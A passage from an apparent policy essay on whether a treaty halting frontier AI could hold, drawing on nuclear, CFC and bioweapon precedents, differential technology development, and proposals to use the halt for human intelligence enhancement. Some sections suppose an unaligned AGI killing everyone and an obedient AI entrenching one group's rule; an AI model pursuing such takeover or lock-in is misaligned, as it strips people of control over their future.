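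Gene synthesis is probably the hardest of these to police completely, since almost every buyer has a good reason to use it and a dangerous project can be small. Checks on orders can still stop careless or inexperienced attackers. Implants are the easiest to regulate for now, because a company needs hospitals, surgeons and official approval. Reprogenetics is cheap and private, but its slowest step is waiting for children to grow up, and nobody can speed that up.

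### Why did some limits work?

Each successful limit had some advantages, but none had all of them. Nuclear bombs needed scarce material that inspectors could count. CFCs had substitutes, and independent scientists could detect cheating from abroad. Cloning a child would bring those responsible little benefit and cause a scandal. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none of these protections against a large state that wanted to cheat.

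It also helped that the limits were clear, since there is little doubt about what counts as testing a nuclear bomb or implanting an edited embryo. The nuclear and ozone treaties also gave poorer or weaker countries a reason to join, such as reactor technology or money for new refrigerators. Governments could do the same in an AI treaty by sharing the benefits of permitted models with countries that gave up building their own.

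These lessons may not carry over to AI, because governments most readily ban what they can do without. Restraint over a technology that nobody badly wanted is weak evidence that countries would hold back one that everyone wants. Of these cases, only nuclear weapons have been a strong and lasting temptation, and the great powers kept them while discouraging other countries from acquiring them. Arms control treaties between the superpowers, such as New START, capped their arsenals but left each with more than enough weapons to destroy the other. A halt to frontier AI, by contrast, would require the leaders to give up what they are racing to build.

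### Is AI easier or harder to limit?

AI is easier to inspect than the biological technologies in the table, but harder to limit. Inspectors can count the advanced chips it needs, and the largest data centres are at least as visible as a uranium enrichment plant. Nobody has found a similar way to monitor gene synthesis. But inspectors will learn less from counting chips as algorithms improve, whereas a nuclear bomb will still need kilograms of uranium or plutonium.

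Demand for AI is much stronger than demand for anything governments have successfully banned. The same AI systems offer military power, commercial profit and help with everyday work, so a limit meant to prevent one danger would usually deprive many people of something they value. There is also no natural line between a useful model and a dangerous one. By Dafoe's reasoning, a country that refused AI would soon come under pressure to adopt it, unless its rivals verifiably refused it too.

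AI also has momentum in Hughes's sense. A limit now threatens investors, suppliers and workers who had no stake in the industry ten years ago. Governments can still shut down an established business, as they did with CFCs, but a replacement for CFCs was ready. A limit on superintelligence avoids some of this difficulty, because nobody yet depends on a superintelligent system. Banning such systems while leaving today's models in use would reduce the returns investors hope for but would affect daily life much less. Such a ban will become harder as people come to rely on more capable models.

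## Does it matter which technology arrives first?

Even if a ban on superintelligence eventually fails, it could change which other technologies exist when someone builds one. Suppose a dangerous technology adds a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe every year until people have a defence against it. If the technology arrives in 2040 and the defence in 2050, the total risk over those ten years is about 18 per cent. An agreement that delays the technology until 2050 would remove that risk. Bringing the defence forward to 2040 would have the same effect, because the risk depends on the gap between the two.

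### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development in 2002 and applied it to AI in his 2014 book. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends that governments and research funders follow this approach by delaying technologies that increase risk and putting more money into ones that reduce it. Some protective technologies make a dangerous technology safer, as coded locks did for American nuclear weapons from the 1960s. Others limit the harm it does, as vaccines can, or replace it, as solar panels can replace coal plants.

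In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. He thinks this would have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. That seems too confident, since someone would still have had to vaccinate the people living there, but inventing vaccines first could plausibly have greatly reduced the harm.

Speeding up a defence also requires less cooperation than banning a danger, because only one funder needs to recognise the defence's value. Preventing a harmful technology requires every laboratory that could build it to hold back. If there were 20 such laboratories, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the technology safe, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one built it.

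Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sets out a philosophy centred on defence in *d/acc*. He favours faster technological progress in general, but wants people to concentrate on technologies that are better for defending than for attacking. The "d" stands for "defensive", and also for "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". According to 80,000 Hours, an earlier essay of his inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for companies that build defensive technology. Such companies don't have to wait for a treaty, but they don't slow AI, so their defences may come too late.

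People can also misjudge which technologies are dangerous. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers then used it in their stealth bomber project. Sandberg considers general-purpose technologies especially hard to judge, and lists human enhancement among the technologies whose overall effect people still dispute. He also reports the argument that building AI sooner could be better because a safe superintelligence could help control other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology. When AI should ideally arrive therefore depends on how dangerous it is compared with the other technologies.

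### Raising human intelligence first

The most ambitious proposal for changing which technology arrives first is to halt AI and use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can work out how to build safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book. They think the alignment problem is solvable, but that today's researchers are too far from solving it to know whether a proposed solution would work. Many AI researchers hope AI will solve the problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and that nobody could check its answer. They consider enhancing people safer because enhanced people would start with ordinary human motives.

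They mean researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who would notice when they were fooling themselves and would expect an idea to work only when it would. Science usually progresses without such people because experiments expose mistakes, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

There is some tension in this proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares trust enhanced people's motives partly because they expect the enhancement to be modest and slow. But few people, if any, have been clearly more capable than Einstein, so there is little evidence about what the character of such people would be like. It is also a guess that greater intelligence would make people much better judges of their own ideas.

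Another advocate, the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, worked for seven years at MIRI on keeping AI from destroying humanity. He concluded that neither he nor anyone else is smart enough to solve the problem, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026). He now promotes reprogenetics. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025, published as tsvibt), he argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) should help with safety more than it adds to the danger, because building a beneficial AI takes more understanding than building a destructive one. He also argues that there would be less reason to gamble on superintelligence if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases.

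Benson-Tilsen also uses what philosophers call a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. But he notes that it might be, because institutions have adapted to people as they are now, and a rapid change could weaken their ability to regulate anything.

### How long would the halt have to last?

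Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI development has to stop first, because enhanced people could not win a race against AI companies. They also expect enhanced researchers to need "years or decades" to solve the problem.

If the halt lasts from 2027 to 2040 and parents conceive the first strongly enhanced children in 2032, those children will be about seven when it ends. They will turn 25 in about 2058, which is 18 years too late. Parents would have had to conceive them in about 2014 for them to be 25 by 2040.

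The table shows when a halt that began in 2027 could end, if the researchers needed 10 or 20 years.

| First strongly enhanced cohort | Reaches 25 in about | End of halt after 10 years' research | End of halt after 20 years' research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceived in 2032 | 2058 | 2068 (41 years) | 2078 (51 years) |
| Born in 2044, if laboratory methods take longer | 2069 | 2079 (52 years) | 2089 (62 years) |
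| Conceived in 2058, after a lightly enhanced generation has grown up | 2084 | 2094 (67 years) | 2104 (77 years) |

So the halt would have to last about 31 years before the first cohort could start, and 40 to 50 years for the plan to have a reasonable chance of working. Conceiving that cohort in 2032 would require fast progress. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant thought $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong technique within five to ten years. Another guessed the whole process would take about 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before they attempted larger changes.

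Enhancing adults would shorten the wait, but no one knows how to do it. Benson-Tilsen explains in an online *FAQ* (2026) why he isn't counting on it. Geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, but a researcher who tests a treatment on an adult's brain might wait a year for one result. Animal tests also can't show whether a treatment raises human intelligence. Benson-Tilsen would probably join an adult enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but none exists.

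A limit on compute alone would not be enough for a treaty that lasted more than 40 years, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Even if core training methods improved by only 30 per cent a year, Steve Byrnes's low estimate, they would become almost 47,000 times more efficient in 41 years. By comparison, the two thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty are only a factor of 100 apart. Governments would therefore have to restrict research as well, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that they could do so completely. He thinks a ban might stop research that needs huge training runs, but probably not theoretical work that people can do on ordinary computers.

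He still thinks enhancement is worth speeding up. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and will kill everyone unless enhanced people have already found a way to prevent this. Finding it in year 40 instead of year 50 would reduce the chance of extinction by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, the reduction would be only about 1 point, because AGI would probably have arrived long before either date.

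The same method shows how much the plan depends on the halt. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of reaching 2058 without AGI is about 20 per cent. If a treaty cut the yearly chance of AGI to 1 per cent until then, the chance of reaching 2058 without it would rise to about 73 per cent. If the treaty lapsed in 2040 and the yearly chance returned to 5 per cent, that figure would be about 35 per cent, and even this may be too high if chips and ideas accumulate during the halt.

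### Would enhanced people make AI safer?

Enhanced people might prefer building AI to making it safe, an argument Benson-Tilsen makes against his own position in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Extra intelligence would help theoretical AI research more than it would help regulation, because the research depends heavily on difficult new ideas, while regulators spend much of their time explaining and negotiating. AI developers can test each idea on a real system, while alignment researchers have to keep many constraints in mind at once and can't yet experiment on the systems they fear. AI companies would also offer enhanced people a lot of money.

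Even if enhancement sped up both kinds of research equally, it might not make anyone safer. If unsafe AI were 30 years away and safe AI 60, doubling the speed of both would cut the waits to 15 and 30 years, and unsafe AI would still come first. The halt would therefore have to hold while enhanced adults were at work, and some of them might be unusually good at getting around it.

A commenter there estimated that about 11 million people already have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Others thought the number was too high, but even if the true figure is one million, intelligence evidently doesn't lead many people to this problem. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that qualities such as wisdom and persistence are probably harder to increase than intelligence. He hopes that if enough people have enhanced children, some of those children will have these qualities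 by chance.

This requires very many enhanced people, so it matters who has access. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap, legal and open to every parent, because a small enhanced group might escape society's control. A commenter on *New cause area*, his essay promoting the idea, objected that the technology's inventors will not decide how societies use it. The commenter fears that a country that embraced enhancement might treat a neighbour that banned it as inferior. Benson-Tilsen also worries that a government might pursue AGI more urgently if its rivals were enhancing people without sharing the method. Unequal access could therefore threaten the halt that the plan depends on.

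Consent is a problem too, because the children can't agree in advance to the genetic risks or to the work that others hope they will do. Benson-Tilsen opposes pressuring parents for humanity's benefit, which he associates with eugenics, and says enhancement should serve families' own choices. Some commenters under the *FAQ* and *New cause area* still consider enhancement too close to eugenics. Benson-Tilsen estimates that public opinion splits roughly 30 to 70 on using the technology to raise intelligence, presumably with most people against it.

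If enhanced people were free to choose their work and one in a hundred chose alignment, a team of 500 would require 50,000 enhanced people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the work to need many enhanced researchers and imagine a "crack team" in a well-designed institution. A government could manage with fewer enhanced people if it raised them for the job, but that would look much more like a breeding programme. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people can reasonably worry that such a group might seize power. They also say that people who reject enhancement can still support a halt and argue later about how to use the time. That is a sensible way to build support for a treaty, but a halt with no plan for ending it safely may be only a delay.

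### Would slowing AI slow the other technologies too?

An agreement can make enhancement arrive first only if it slows AI more than it slows enhancement. There is little direct evidence of how much biotechnology and neurotechnology depend on frontier AI, but the kind of work they involve gives some indication.

Genetics seems to depend least on advanced AI. The *FAQ* describes reprogenetics as a combination of statistical genetics, reproductive science and stem-cell biology, which are all advancing for other reasons. The genetic data come from biobanks, and Benson-Tilsen thinks the main work left is in stem-cell laboratories. Calculating a polygenic score takes little compute. Fitting a simple model of a million genetic variants to data from half a million people, with a thousand passes through the data, would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. MIRI's draft would let anyone use about three million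 times that much compute without permission.

Neural decoding can also use small models, and developers of implants spend much of their time on electrodes, surgery and trials. A halt would slow this work only slightly if medical uses stayed legal.

Brain mapping is more exposed to these limits because software has to process so many images. If it performed 10,000 operations per byte (an invented but modest figure), one pass through the two zettabytes of data from a human brain would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 20 times MIRI's training limit, which wouldn't apply to running finished software. A thousand H100s could finish in about eight months, while the 16 that the draft allows outside monitored sites would need about 40 years. Brain mappers would therefore need space in monitored data centres, and a cap on chip production could hold them back.

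Frontier AI is becoming useful for designing proteins in drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug needs three years of design and eight years of testing. If AI made design three times as fast, the total would fall from 11 years to nine. A freeze would give up those two years, and perhaps more if better AI also helped researchers choose drugs that were less likely to fail.

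Researchers in all these fields could keep using existing AI under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues want its research restrictions to be narrow, so most biology would be unaffected, but the restrictions might affect a project to discover how brains learn efficiently. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI designed specifically for biotechnology could help researchers enhance human intelligence. A treaty would have to exempt such systems if they needed large training runs.

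A halt would therefore probably slow these technologies much less than it would slow AI. If it delayed AI by 30 years and enhancement by five, enhancement would gain 25 years relative to AI. The halt would delay enhancement by longer if continued AI progress would have made biologists vastly more productive in the 2030s. But in that case AI would probably have brought about the transition before any enhanced child grew up.

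### Do early choices last?

Changing which technology arrives first matters most if people can't easily undo the results. Sandberg notes that the first technology to arrive often attracts the most investment, sets the standards and shapes the laws that later ones face. Safety features are also hard to add later. The American military, for example, resented the coded locks on its nuclear weapons and may have kept the codes set to all zeros for years.

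Decisions about control can last a long time too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognises only the original five nuclear powers, although four other countries now have the bomb. A company or government that controlled the first superintelligence might gain a much larger and longer-lasting advantage. Human rulers die and their supporters change their minds, but an obedient AI could enforce the same instructions indefinitely.

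Values might become fixed without anyone seizing power. One reader of Plan A imagined religious believers asking their AI assistants to keep them faithful. Others might do the same to prove their loyalty, until whole communities could no longer change their minds. If enhanced people came first, they would presumably argue, grow old and have children who disagreed with them, which would leave more time to correct mistakes.

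There is some historical reason to doubt that early choices last so long. Canada banned margarine in 1886, largely because dairy farmers lobbied against it, but lifted the ban in 1949. Engineers replaced relays with vacuum tubes, then replaced the tubes with transistors. Sandberg points out that most research on the lasting effects of early technological choices covers fairly short periods. Bostrom's conjecture also implies that humanity will eventually gain the same capabilities whatever order they come in, though it doesn't cover who will control them. Another participant in the Plan A discussion would be surprised if even a dogmatic space settlement kept the same beliefs for more than a few hundred years.

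A political order that people had a 1 per cent chance of overturning each year would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. It would have an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if the yearly risk were about 0.07 per cent. Nobody knows whether AI could make a political order that stable, because no government has had machines that could enforce its orders without human help.

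An agreement on AI would itself be an early choice that could shape later ones. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto changes to the limits. If the halt lasted 50 years, then in the 2070s these two governments might still be deciding who could build advanced AI, even if other countries had become just as powerful.
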